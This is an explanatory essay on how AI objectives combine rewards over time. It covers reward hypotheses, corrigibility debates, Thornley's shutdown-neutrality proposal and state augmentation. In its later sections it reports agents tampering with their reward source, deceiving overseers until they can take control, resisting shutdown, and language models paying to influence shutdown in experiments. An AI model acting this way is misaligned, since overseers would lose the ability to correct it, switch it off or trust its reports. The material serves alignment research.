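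Comparing policies requires one more assumption, because a policy may run forever. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as better if its histories are preferable at every length beyond some point, which avoids choosing a final moment. In the water example, Sacrifice has the highest undiscounted total from the seventh quarter onwards, so it ranks first regardless of the totals in the first six quarters. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) call this a natural way to compare policies, but only one of several.

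*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* ranks similar conditions by strength. Under the weakest, memorylessness, the past doesn't affect preferences about the future. Each step then has a reward and a multiplier on the value of everything that follows. Additivity is stronger and fixes all the multipliers at 1. If someone prefers one version of a year's first half and one version of its second half, additivity requires them to prefer the combination. Memorylessness doesn't, because the better first half can reduce the value of what follows.

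Under the strongest condition, path-obliviousness, only the start and the end matter. The utility of a path is then φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ of the state, the same form as undiscounted potential shaping. The paper's examples are chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, in contrast to gymnastics, figure skating and diving, where judges mark the whole performance. Path-obliviousness implies additivity, so someone who favors adding up value along the path can consistently accept that only the result matters in chess.

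Adding up rewards along a path is easier to defend than discounting them at a fixed rate. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes an agent that walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. The agent can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis assigns utilities to seven routes, and none of these utilities looks irrational. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the rewards that match five of the utilities give the other two routes −30 and −20, which ranks those two in the wrong order. No other fixed discount factor below 1 corrects the ranking.

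Pitis's axioms include dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank its plans the same way just before and just after it takes an action. The axioms lead to a discount factor that varies with the state and action and can exceed 1, as long as there is discounting in the long run. But Pitis also proves that a reward with a fixed discount factor can always match the true utility of the best policy, with errors only in the utilities of worse policies. How much these errors matter depends on how close training gets to the best policy.

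### Goals that no sum can express

Suppose a drought forces the town to cut off water to one of two districts in each of two weeks. The residents want to share the burden, so neither district should lose water twice, but either may go first. Let n₁ and s₁ be the scores for cutting off the north or the south in week one, and n₂ and s₂ the scores for week two.

For north–south to beat north–north, n₁ + s₂ must exceed n₁ + n₂, so s₂ > n₂.

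For south–north to beat south–south, s₁ + n₂ must exceed s₁ + s₂, so n₂ > s₂.

No numbers satisfy both. The opposite wish, to do the same thing both times, fails in the same way, and discounting doesn't help.

This follows the pattern of a two-state example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). The agent must take a different action in each state, but any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. In another example from the paper, a robot on a grid may go in any direction but must keep going that way. Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state failure to the fifth axiom, because the value of the second choice depends on the first. Recording the first choice in the state removes the contradiction.

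Such goals are not rare, at least in small worlds. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward, and the share that could be fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. If a suitable reward exists for a known environment, a fast algorithm can find it. But a task with a suitable reward in each of two environments may have no single reward that works in both, which is a problem for a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate.

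The rule "never fall below a level" raises a different problem, because a sum counts violations and the rule is only about whether any occur. Suppose the town gives its AI a fixed penalty for each quarter in which wellbeing drops below 5. One plan has a 10 percent chance of four bad quarters, and another has a 40 percent chance of one. Both have an expected total of 0.4 penalties, although the first plan is only a quarter as likely to break the rule.

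Skalse and Abate prove a more general limit for agents with several rewards, such as one for safety and one for speed. A single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the total for each reward. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot express an objective that maximises one total once another reaches a threshold, gives one total absolute priority, or ranks policies by their worst total.

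They also show that attitudes to risk mostly cannot be written into a Markov reward. Many people would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble averages 5.5. Expected utility theory represents this preference by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to each payoff. The certain 5 then scores about 2.2 and the gamble about 1.7. To do the same in reinforcement learning, the designer would need new step-by-step rewards whose total ranks sequences in the same order as the square root of the old total, but isn't just a rescaling of the old total. If γ is at least 0.5 and every sequence of states and actions is possible, no such rewards exist, because the value of a gamble depends on how much the agent has already collected. The designer has more freedom when the environment rules out many sequences, but needs to know the environment in detail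 to use that freedom.

Some instructions concern what the agent *could* do. For example, "Always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep a way back open, even if it never uses it. In a known environment, a designer could list the states with no way back and penalise them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward expresses such an instruction in all environments, since the same state may allow a return in one environment but not in another.

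These theorems are about exact rankings under a fixed description of the state. They do not show that a sum will lead to bad behaviour in a given task, and a rough approximation may be good enough. Skalse and Abate leave the downsides of approximating to later work.

### Other ways to combine rewards

Recent work keeps the rewards for single moments but changes how the agent combines them. Tang and colleagues show that many alternatives to the sum can still be computed one reward at a time if the agent keeps a few running statistics. It needs the highest and lowest rewards to compute the range, and the total and the count to compute the average. Abel and Ho point to 2025 research on goals such as keeping a total within set limits.

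Experiments suggest that the gain depends on the task. In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft without going too fast. One group was penalized for its highest speed during the flight, and the other for the square of its speed at every moment. The group penalized for its highest speed consistently achieved a better trade-off between peak speed and landing quality.

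The same researchers then trained agents to invest in stock indices with a high Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation. Agents that maximised the ratio directly reached 13.3 on the years they trained on, against 10.5 for agents that maximised an additive approximation. On later years that neither group had seen, the ratios were 0.51 and 0.53 respectively, with no significant difference, so maximising the ratio directly had mainly helped the agents fit the training years.

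Abandoning the sum can also mean dropping one of the axioms behind it. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop continuity so that safety can come first. Any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, then makes a lottery worse than every safe one. The reward becomes a pair of numbers, and the agent uses the second only to break ties in the first. Both numbers still add up along the path, so the objective is still cumulative. Taken literally, though, this objective would have the town give up any amount of wellbeing to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Since nearly every plan carries some risk, the second number would seldom affect the agent's choice.

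A limit on an average breaks independence instead. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which an agent must maximise its expected main reward while keeping its expected safety reward at 0 or above. Writing the main reward first in each pair, option A is an even chance of (1, −1) or (0, +1), and option B is (1, −1) for certain. B fails the safety limit and A just meets it, so the agent chooses A. Now suppose a fair coin is tossed first, with heads giving (0, +1) whatever the agent chose and tails giving the chosen option. B's expected safety reward rises to 0, which meets the limit, and its expected main reward is 0.5, against 0.25 for A. The agent therefore plans to take B, but if it applied the rule afresh after seeing tails, it would switch to A.

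Such reversals are the best argument for adding up value where possible. The argument is weaker when the axiom is in doubt, and ordinary judgement supports the fifth axiom less than the others.

### Lives that improve and lives that decline

In "Well-Being and Time" (1991), the philosopher David Velleman compares two lives with equal totals of momentary wellbeing. One begins with deprivation and setbacks and rises to success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then slides into misery. Most people think the first life is better, but if we judge them by adding up momentary wellbeing, they are equally good.

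Discounting makes the conflict worse. Wellbeing of 3, 5, 7 and 9 over four quarters sums to 24, as does the same sequence in reverse, but any fixed discount factor below 1 gives the falling sequence the higher score. At γ = 0.9, with the first quarter counted in full, the falling sequence scores about 21.5 and the rising one about 19.7.

Velleman's explanation involves more than a preference for lives that improve over time. He imagines a person who has ten years of marital trouble followed by contentment. In one version, the marriage ends and the person happily remarries. In the other, the couple work through their problems and their marriage matures. The moments may be equally good in both versions, but in the second the bad years helped build the later happiness instead of being wasted. On this view, later events change what earlier ones contribute to the value of a life, which the fifth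 axiom forbids.

A defender of sums can question whether the totals are equal. Someone in decline feels regret and dread, and someone whose life is improving feels hope and pride. The scores for each moment should already include these feelings, but it is hard to imagine the two lives without counting them again. The intuition that the improving life is better may therefore partly come from imagining unequal totals. This reply weakens the case based on rising and falling lives, but it has less force against the marriage example, which changes how the years relate to each other but not how any of them felt.

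The additive side has a better reply when the objective is for an AI, because a bonus for improvement would give the AI a reason to make the start of the year bad. Suppose the town adds 1 for each quarter that improves on the last. Steady still scores 24, but a plan with wellbeing of 3, 5, 7 and 8 scores 26, even though its total wellbeing is only 23. Velleman could rightly object that an engineered rise has none of the meaning he cares about, but a designer would then have to write that meaning into the objective.

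### Securing the source of the reward

In the reward hypothesis, the agent maximises a number it receives, rather than the residents' wellbeing itself. That number might come from a survey, pass along a cable and be stored in a computer's memory, and a capable agent could interfere at any of those points.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would probably tamper with how it receives reward. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going. A camera reads the display and sends the number to an agent as its reward. Two theories fit everything the agent has seen: reward depends on the number on the box, or on the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The paper produces a high reward, which supports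 the second theory. Designers cannot train the agent out of tampering by withholding reward whenever they catch it, because that result also fits the theory that reward is whatever number the agent receives.

An agent with a cumulative objective can gain more reward at every moment after its first success, so it has a reason to protect the camera, the paper and itself for as long as reward is being added up. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the prospect of tampering later gives an agent reasons to avoid shutdown and deceive people now. Until it could take control, it might earn its reward honestly only to avoid suspicion.

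An agent has much more reason to seize the source of its reward if it gives weight to the distant future and risks being shut down. Suppose an honest agent earns 0.8 per step forever, while an agent that has seized the source earns 1. Seizing it takes ten steps without reward, and a failed attempt means no reward ever again. With a discount factor of γ, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success times γ¹⁰ exceeds 0.8. At γ = 0.9 that is impossible, and at γ = 0.99 the chance has to be above about 88 percent. If people also have a 1 percent chance of switching off the honest agent at each step, and could not switch off one that had seized control, the threshold at γ = 0.99 falls to about 44 percent.

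Cohen and colleagues' argument rests on six assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about its reward at least as well as people do, and plan rationally under uncertainty. It must not have a strong built-in bias towards the theory of reward its designers intended, and it must be able to test that theory without giving up much reward. Its available actions must make it physically possible to interfere with the reward, and it must be able to outwit the people trying to stop it. A narrow system such as a chess program fails several of these conditions. The assumptions about capability become easier to satisfy as AI improves, so the one about bias deserves the most attention.

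Turner argues that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal, which challenges the premise that the agent plans for reward. If training leaves an agent caring about clean water, the agent has no special interest in the camera. The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues make this argument harder to rely on, because the model increasingly followed the grader as training went on.

Another reply changes what the agent adds up. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, proposes current-RF (reward function) optimisation, in which the agent predicts future events and scores them with the reward function it has now. Rewriting the function to return the maximum reward would therefore not raise a future's score. The objective is still a sum, so the incentive to rewrite the function comes from summing whatever rewards the agent receives, rather than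 from summing itself. But the agent could still falsify the function's inputs, and the method requires a reward function that the designers can write down or learn correctly.

Cohen and colleagues also discuss other remedies and raise worries about each. These remedies include myopia, where the agent considers only the near future; imitation of people; and quantilisation, where the agent picks at random from the better actions a person might take rather than choosing the best one. The calculation above shows why myopia helps, but a myopic agent would also have no reason to build a reservoir.

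Scoring only the final state would shorten the period over which the agent has a reason to seek control, but it would still have a reason to make the last reading high. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, show that a related danger extends to any fixed objective that scores outcomes, even when an outcome is a whole trajectory of observations. They compare an untrained robot that acts at random, falls over and lies there with a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent can safely maximise an objective only if the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. With less information, the agent does worse than one acting at random, though limiting its capabilities by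 the right amount gives valuable results. The theorem doesn't cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as training an AI to imitate what people do.

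## The case for caring how the AI acts along the way

If the town's water AI lied to residents about the reservoir and nobody was worse off for believing it, the lie would not lower the AI's score under an end-state objective or a sum of quarterly wellbeing. Only a conduct preference for honesty would penalize it. Some of the things people most want from an AI, such as letting them switch it off, may also be matters of conduct.

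### Remaining in control and ending up in control

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes (2021) distinguishes preferences over future states from all other preferences. An agent with preferences over future states compares plans by the state of the world after they finish, usually long after. It may care about several dates, such as the years 3000 and 4000, as long as the period when it carries out the plan matters little to its decision. Other preferences can depend on what happens during that period.

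Byrnes applies this contrast to corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets people switch it off or change its goals, and it repairs its off switch if the switch breaks. It also doesn't press the switch itself or talk people into pressing it. An AI that only wants whatever future its overseer would want might instead resist shutdown, kill the overseer and dissect the brain to learn which future that was, and then build it. Byrnes suspects that preferences purely over future states can't produce corrigibility, because people want to be able to turn the AI off while it is carrying out its plan.

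Byrnes sketches a paperclip-making AI that judges each plan by how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". It combines the two judgements, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both. The word "remain" is essential because if the AI only wanted humans to "ultimately wind up in control", it could disempower them now and restore their power much later.

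Suppose the AI scores two plans out of 10.

| Plan | Paperclips in the end | Humans remain in control | Humans ultimately wind up in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work under supervision | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Take over, then hand power back | 10 | 1 | 10 |

With equal weights, supervision averages 8 under either criterion, while the takeover averages 5.5 under "remain" and 10 under "wind up". Even under "remain", the takeover scores higher if control gets less than about 31 percent of the weight. If the paperclip score had no upper limit, enough paperclips could outweigh the loss of control at any fixed weight.

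Byrnes gave an example in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), an essay on why aligning AI is hard. A superintelligent AI that wants a particular person to end up with power might lock them up somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can, and hand it over later. An AI that wants the person to have power throughout would presumably accept correction from them. Byrnes offers this as a toy example and doesn't recommend it as a way to motivate an AI.

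A cumulative objective could also count the time in prison if it scored the person's power at every moment. Byrnes's criterion differs from a sum because the AI compares the whole plan with a concept. Many of people's concepts stretch over time, such as the idea of going to a football game, which includes the trip, the match and what people expect to happen afterwards. Byrnes expects future AIs to learn such concepts from books and videos, as people do.

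The paperclip maker still has a goal about the future, and Byrnes thinks any powerful AI needs one. An AI without one would struggle to invent technology or do original research, so it couldn't help protect the world from more dangerous AIs.

### Wishes about the process

People's wishes often seem to concern what happens along the way. *An argument that consequentialism is incomplete* (2024) gives the example of someone who wants to climb a mountain. An adviser who thinks only about results could offer to put them on the summit or give them the feeling of having climbed it, but neither would satisfy their wish to climb. Play and respecting other people's wishes are similar. A person may know what they are unwilling to do to others without having an end result in mind.

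One objection is that caring about the path can send a person in circles. A character in Greg Egan's fiction spends thousands of hours carving table legs, forgetting the last time to enjoy the next. The essay's reply is that goals about results also go wrong at the extremes, since maximising happiness might end in vats of goo that feels happy.

Some readers objected that "I climb the mountain" can itself be the result a person wants. The essay's author replied that anyone can rewrite any wish this way, which makes the label "result" meaningless. A stronger objection came from a reader who would give up the climb on learning that an hour's run would be more enjoyable, which suggests that the wish to climb was only a rough guide to enjoyment. This is probably true of some wishes about process, but many people would refuse to deceive a friend even if the lie made the evening more pleasant. As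 Byrnes argues, if people care about any process for its own sake, building AIs that care only about future states would be a mistake.

Preferences over actions also don't have to make an agent incompetent. Suppose a trading program maximises profit, and a designer builds a law-abiding copy of it. The copy scores 1 for making the same trade as the original when that trade is legal, 1 for making no trade when the original would break the law, and 0 for anything else. The copy gives up only the profits from illegal trades, and its designer doesn't need to know which trades are best. But someone has to judge which trades are legal, and courts take far longer to do that than markets take to show a profit. The original also has to be safe enough to train.

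### Passing the preference on

A capable AI may build other AIs or rewrite itself. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 2*, Jeremy Gillen argued that an AI's preference about its own conduct may not survive this. An AI that wants more people to stay alive will build a successor that wants the same, but one that only objects to committing murder itself has less reason to pass the objection on, because a murder by its successor is not its own act.

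Byrnes had answered part of this in 2021, arguing that an AI's plan to remove its own corrigibility, or to build a successor without any, would score badly on keeping humans in control. This doesn't help if the AI makes the change by accident. In 2025 Byrnes added that an AI can want the world to keep a certain property continuously. Such a goal doesn't depend on who acts, so it carries over to successors, but it still isn't only about the distant future. Gillen agreed that goals like this work well with self-modification but would still call them consequentialist.

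The objection therefore applies to only some conduct preferences. A water AI that wants never to lie to residents could still commission another system to lie for it, but wanting residents always to have true information would rule that out. This broader preference is also dangerous, though, because it gives the AI a reason to silence anyone else who might mislead the residents. Byrnes claims only that such preferences don't produce every dangerous instrumental incentive at full strength.

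Wishes about one's own character might also extend to what one builds. Byrnes suggests that someone who builds a robot to murder a friend has still been a bad friend, but is unsure whether this notion of responsibility would survive scrutiny. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, imagined an AI that values honesty and loyalty for their own sake. Its developers tell it to build a successor with integrity, and to say so if it wouldn't really try. Greenblatt thinks the AI would either pass its values on or admit that it would not. Gillen accepted this for an AI that already holds such values robustly, but doubted that anyone knows how to instil them.

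### Sincere preferences and loopholes

Gillen's example of a preference purely about one's own conduct is disgust at picking up insects. People who feel it may be happy for someone else to pick the insects up, and may want to lose the disgust if it gets in the way of something important. Gillen argues that any agent with a rule and other goals will look for plans that satisfy both. The agent sees these plans as clever solutions, but its designers may see them as loopholes.

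Byrnes thinks this confuses a preference with a rule that the AI follows grudgingly. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses all their ingenuity to be one. Greenblatt likewise thinks that an AI with real integrity wouldn't want to search for loopholes. Gillen replied that integrity, at least for Gillen, depends heavily on results. It includes asking whether the other person ends up better off by their own standards, along with softer rules, such as respecting privacy, that guard against rationalising harm.

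An AI can be sincere about a concept that differs from the one its designers had in mind, so sincerity doesn't settle the question. For example, its concept of human control might include people who approve every decision after reading slanted reports. The AI could then choose slanted reports without thinking of them as a trick. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object exploited a similar gap in how people judged a result. Byrnes proposes that the AI should notice when a plan stretches its concepts too far, and then either give the plan a lower score or ask a person. Byrnes concedes that how to make this work is a hard and open question.

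### The cost in capability

An AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control. Byrnes accepts this, and points out that an AI that wants people to flourish has the same disadvantage. It is less powerful than an AI that is free to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its factories rusting. An AI with this disadvantage could still be capable, since people also care about more than future states and have invented rocket engines.

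Competition might still favour AIs that don't care how they act along the way. Byrnes answers in *Foom & Doom 2* that an AI needs only enough concern for the future to prevent rivals from emerging. This answer depends on a single AI prevailing, as Byrnes expects. It is less reassuring if many AIs compete for a long time.

Training may be a greater threat. It selects for high reward, and the models that get the most may be those that pursue it by any means. Byrnes calls this problem "real and scary" for the reward functions that practical reinforcement learning normally uses. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 increasingly followed the grader, which gives some support to this worry. Byrnes thinks the human brain builds compassion through a different type of reward function, but says the science of such functions is underdeveloped.

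### What Yudkowsky assumed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that corrigibility is "anti-natural" for powerful AIs. In a 2021 essay, Byrnes traced this view to the assumption that such AIs will have preferences only about future states. Byrnes cited several of Yudkowsky's writings, including an essay on coherent decisions. Byrnes says the argument in that essay works only if the agent cares about what it ends up with.

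Others in the two discussions disagreed. One pointed out that the 2015 corrigibility paper by Soares and colleagues defines its utility function over complete histories of a three-step scenario. Another said that Yudkowsky and MIRI apply utility to whole worlds, so an agent could want diamonds in one age of the universe and paperclips in the next. Gillen did not find the assumption stated in the passages Byrnes cited, and noted that Yudkowsky usually makes clear what the agent wants in each thought experiment.

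Byrnes remained unconvinced, but added a note to the 2025 essay acknowledging a possible misreading of Yudkowsky. Byrnes still suspects that Yudkowsky would state the point correctly if asked but hasn't applied it throughout his thinking about AI risk. The formal papers show that corrigibility researchers did not consider only end states. Whether Yudkowsky's informal arguments depend on the narrower assumption is open to interpretation, and the answer matters less than the length of the dispute suggests. Gillen also expects advanced AIs to have a mixture of preferences.

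### Writing the preference down

One critic said that Byrnes's proposal in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* was too vague to test. The critic wanted him to write "the humans remain in control" as a mathematical function in a toy world, and to specify how the AI should weigh it against making paperclips. A weight large enough to keep the AI safe might also make it useless. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to formalise fuzzy concepts that extend over time, and that the essay was only meant to rebut the claim that this approach must fail. That is a fair defence of the essay, but building the AI would still require the missing details.

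An off switch shows how much the details matter. In the same discussion, Byrnes described a ranking that a person might hold:

1. Nobody presses the switch.
2. Someone presses the switch and the AI turns off.
3. Someone presses the switch and the AI stays on.

An AI with this ranking would have a reason to stop people from pressing the switch. Swapping the top two would give it a reason to make them press it. People want the AI to turn off *if* they press the switch, but a single path shows only what happened when they pressed it or what happened when they didn't. Skalse and Abate's example of always being able to return to the start has the same difficulty, because it also concerns what could happen. Byrnes agreed that the AI's concept of human control would need to involve causes and counterfactuals.

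### Preferences only between paths of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a condition that is simple enough to state exactly. It concerns the length of a path, meaning how long the AI runs before it shuts down. Thornley calls it Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of paths of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two paths of different lengths.

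Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would choose that option every time, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that analyses a dataset. If it shuts down after 50,000 time steps, it can deliver an analysis that scores 5 or 3. If it shuts down after 100,000 steps, it can deliver one that scores 9 or 7. An agent that satisfies POST chooses at random between delivering the 5 at the earlier shutdown and the 9 at the later one, and never delivers the 3 or the 7.

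No function that gives each path a single score can represent these preferences. The agent has no preference between the early 5 and the late 9, or between the early 5 and the late 7, so all three paths would need the same score. But the agent prefers the late 9 to the late 7. POST therefore violates completeness, one of the axioms that Bowling and colleagues used to derive a utility function over histories.

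Thornley deliberately gives up completeness. If an agent were merely indifferent between a short path and a long one, any improvement to the long path would make the agent prefer it and give the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Under POST, no improvement to either path, however large, creates a preference between them.

### Neutrality about when shutdown happens

A deployed AI usually can't be certain when it will shut down. For such cases, Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply Neutrality, roughly that the agent never accepts a worse result to make one shutdown time more likely than another. Suppose two options could each lead to shutdown at any of the same set of times. If one option gives a better result at some of those times and at least as good a result at the rest, the agent chooses it, regardless of how likely each option makes each time.

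In an example from Cullen and colleagues, an AI summarising a legal case can spend some of its time writing a script that makes a later shutdown more likely, but doing so lowers the quality of the summary.

| Option | Shutdown at 60,000 steps | Shutdown at 110,000 steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't write the script | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.10 |
| Write the script | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.50 |

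An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script. A neutral agent compares the scores at each shutdown time and doesn't write it, because not writing it scores 3 rather than 1 at the earlier time and 9 rather than 7 at the later one. Intuitively, giving up 2 points at both times to make the later shutdown more likely would mean treating a longer path as better than a shorter one, which POST rules out.

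Thornley argues that a neutral agent won't resist shutdown, even if it has bad goals, because resisting normally takes effort or resources. POST is a failsafe in case the agent's goals are bad, and it doesn't prevent the agent from doing harm before people switch it off. It also doesn't rule out creating other agents, if that looks worthwhile at every shutdown time. Thornley replies that exact copies of a neutral agent would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't spend effort or resources to keep its new agents secret. To create agents that weren't neutral, it would probably have to set up a training process, which people could watch for.

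### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley's training method rewards an agent for varying the length of its paths. The agent plays many rounds of the same task and can't tell which lengths it chose before. Its reward in each round is its score divided by the best possible score for the length it chose, multiplied by a factor that shrinks each time it repeats that length. Before that factor is applied, scoring 5 out of 5 on a short path counts as much as scoring 9 out of 9 on a long one.

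For example, suppose each repeat of a length multiplies the reward by 0.9, ignoring an adjustment for the number of rounds played. Over four rounds, an agent that always chooses the late 9 earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44. An agent that chooses each length twice earns 3.8. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it has to choose at random to mix the lengths.

The experiments measure two things. Usefulness is the fraction of the best possible score that the agent achieves for the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length:

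−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) found that simple agents in small grid worlds learned to be both useful and neutral. When an agent can choose between two trajectory lengths, its neutrality score is 0 if it always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

Cullen and colleagues extended this work to neural networks in April 2026. Their agents collected coins in grid worlds and could press a button to delay shutdown. In worlds they hadn't seen in training, agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0 on neutrality. Agents trained with Thornley's reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm. They were also 11 or 17 percent more useful, possibly because choosing at random stopped them from adapting too closely to the training worlds.

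The same team fine-tuned language models on 2,048 written choices like the dataset example. In the first version of the paper, the team reported that the method roughly halved the probability of paying to influence shutdown. A later review found that the order of the options had partly caused these results. In October 2026, the team published new results with larger models, options in random order, and brief reasoning before each answer.

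In the new experiments, four models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on neutrality in unfamiliar tasks, where choosing evenly at random would score about 0.90 on average. Models trained with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06. All of them scored at least 0.99 on usefulness. The harder test used 500 choices like the legal summary, where the shutdown time is uncertain, unlike in the training examples. A follow-up used 300 choices in which influencing shutdown raised the expected score only slightly. The table shows how often the models gave something up to influence shutdown.

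| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, Thornley's reward | Small-gain test, ordinary reward | Small-gain test, Thornley's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

Training moved every model towards neutrality, but on the main test all four still gave something up to influence shutdown in at least about two thirds of their answers. A fully neutral model would never do so. Randomness alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since it would push the rates towards 50 percent, and two models fell below 50 percent on the small-gain test. In control tests, the models still influenced shutdown at least 95 percent of the time when doing so improved their scores at the possible shutdown times. All the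 tests used written scenarios, so they don't show what a model would do if it could actually prevent its own shutdown.

### The value of staying on

The main criticism of the proposal is that a longer run is often better for the people the AI serves. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a grid world that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. The loss grows with the value of the extra time. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long game 100, an agent that always extended the game would collect 100 and a neutral agent would average 50.5. Both would receive the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length.

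Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a person who refuses to pay taxes. The person reasons that they will be better off having kept the money, whether or not they go to jail. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as a neutral agent ignores its influence on how long it runs.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They chose it because rewarding the total score would teach agents to prefer longer paths. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, but the team has left testing that claim to future work. Their usefulness may vary between tasks. Neutrality does little harm when an AI has no good way to affect how long it runs, but it could seriously harm a town if the water AI wouldn't spend anything on keeping itself running through a storm.

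Thorstad suggests that an AI could instead shut down when asked. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting, but prefer to drop it once its owner asks. Similarly, an AI that cares about people's wishes could prefer to keep running until they ask it to stop. This is a conduct preference because it distinguishes a path where the AI complies with a request from one where the AI ignores it. It would also let the AI run longer when nobody objects.

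The evidence that current models respond in this way is mixed. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models solved maths problems and were told partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the thirteen models resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting entirely once their instructions explained how to comply.

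Thornley doubts that training can reliably make an AI averse to resisting shutdown, and expects neutrality to be easier to train because trainers can directly observe the length of a path. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well POST and alternative conditions carry over to unfamiliar situations.

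## Whether the difference depends on what counts as a state

An end-state objective can include a rule against lying to residents, even though the rule seems to be about conduct, if the final state records what the AI said. Suppose the town keeps a log of everything its water AI tells people, with a note of whether each statement was true. The log still exists at the end of the year, so "the AI told no lies" is a fact about the final state, and the objective can reward it. On this view, the choice between scoring end states and scoring paths is a choice about how to describe the state. A designer who puts enough of the past into the state can write any history objective as an end-state objective.

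### Storing the past in the state

For a sum, the state needs one more number, z, which holds the running total. It starts at 0 and grows by each quarter's score:

z_0 = 0, z_(t+1) = z_t + r(s_(t+1))

The larger state is the pair (s_t, z_t), where z_t is the total score so far. The end-state objective U(s_T, z_T) = z_T ranks every path exactly as the sum of scores does. For the worst-quarter rule, z_t is instead the lowest score so far.

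| Plan | Wellbeing | Running total | Lowest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 12, 18, 24 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Sacrifice | 1, 1, 1, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 13 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Spend-down | 9, 9, 8, 2 | 9, 18, 26, 28 | 9, 9, 8, 2 |

The final entry in each cell gives the plan's score for the last quarter, the sum and the worst quarter, so three end-state objectives on the larger state reproduce all three rankings. For a discounted sum, the state must also record how many quarters have passed, because the weight γ^t depends on that number. A rule against lying requires only a flag that changes from 0 to 1 at the first lie and stays there. If no shorter record is enough, the state can hold the full list of past states and actions, which makes every function of the path a function of the final state.

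### Three forms in control theory

In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft, these conversions are routine. A controller chooses an input u(t), the state x(t) changes according to ẋ = f(x, u), and the aim is to minimise a cost:

J = φ(x(T)) + ∫ L(x(t), u(t)) dt

A problem is in Mayer form if the objective has only the final term φ, in Lagrange form if it has only the integral of L, and in Bolza form if it has both. To turn a Bolza problem into a Mayer problem, the designer adds a variable z with z(0) = 0 and ż = L(x, u). At time T, z equals the integral, so the objective becomes φ(x(T)) + z(T), which depends only on the final values of x and z.

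The town would have a Bolza objective if it added up wellbeing and also gave 2 points for each unit of stored water left at the end of the year. Suppose the town starts with 5 units.

| Plan | Stored water after each quarter | Bolza or Mayer score | Lagrange score for each quarter | Lagrange total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 24 + 10 = 34 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 |
| Sacrifice | 6, 8, 10, 9 | 13 + 18 = 31 | 3, 5, 5, 8 | 21 |
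| Spend-down | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 28 + 2 = 30 | 5, 7, 6, 2 | 20 |

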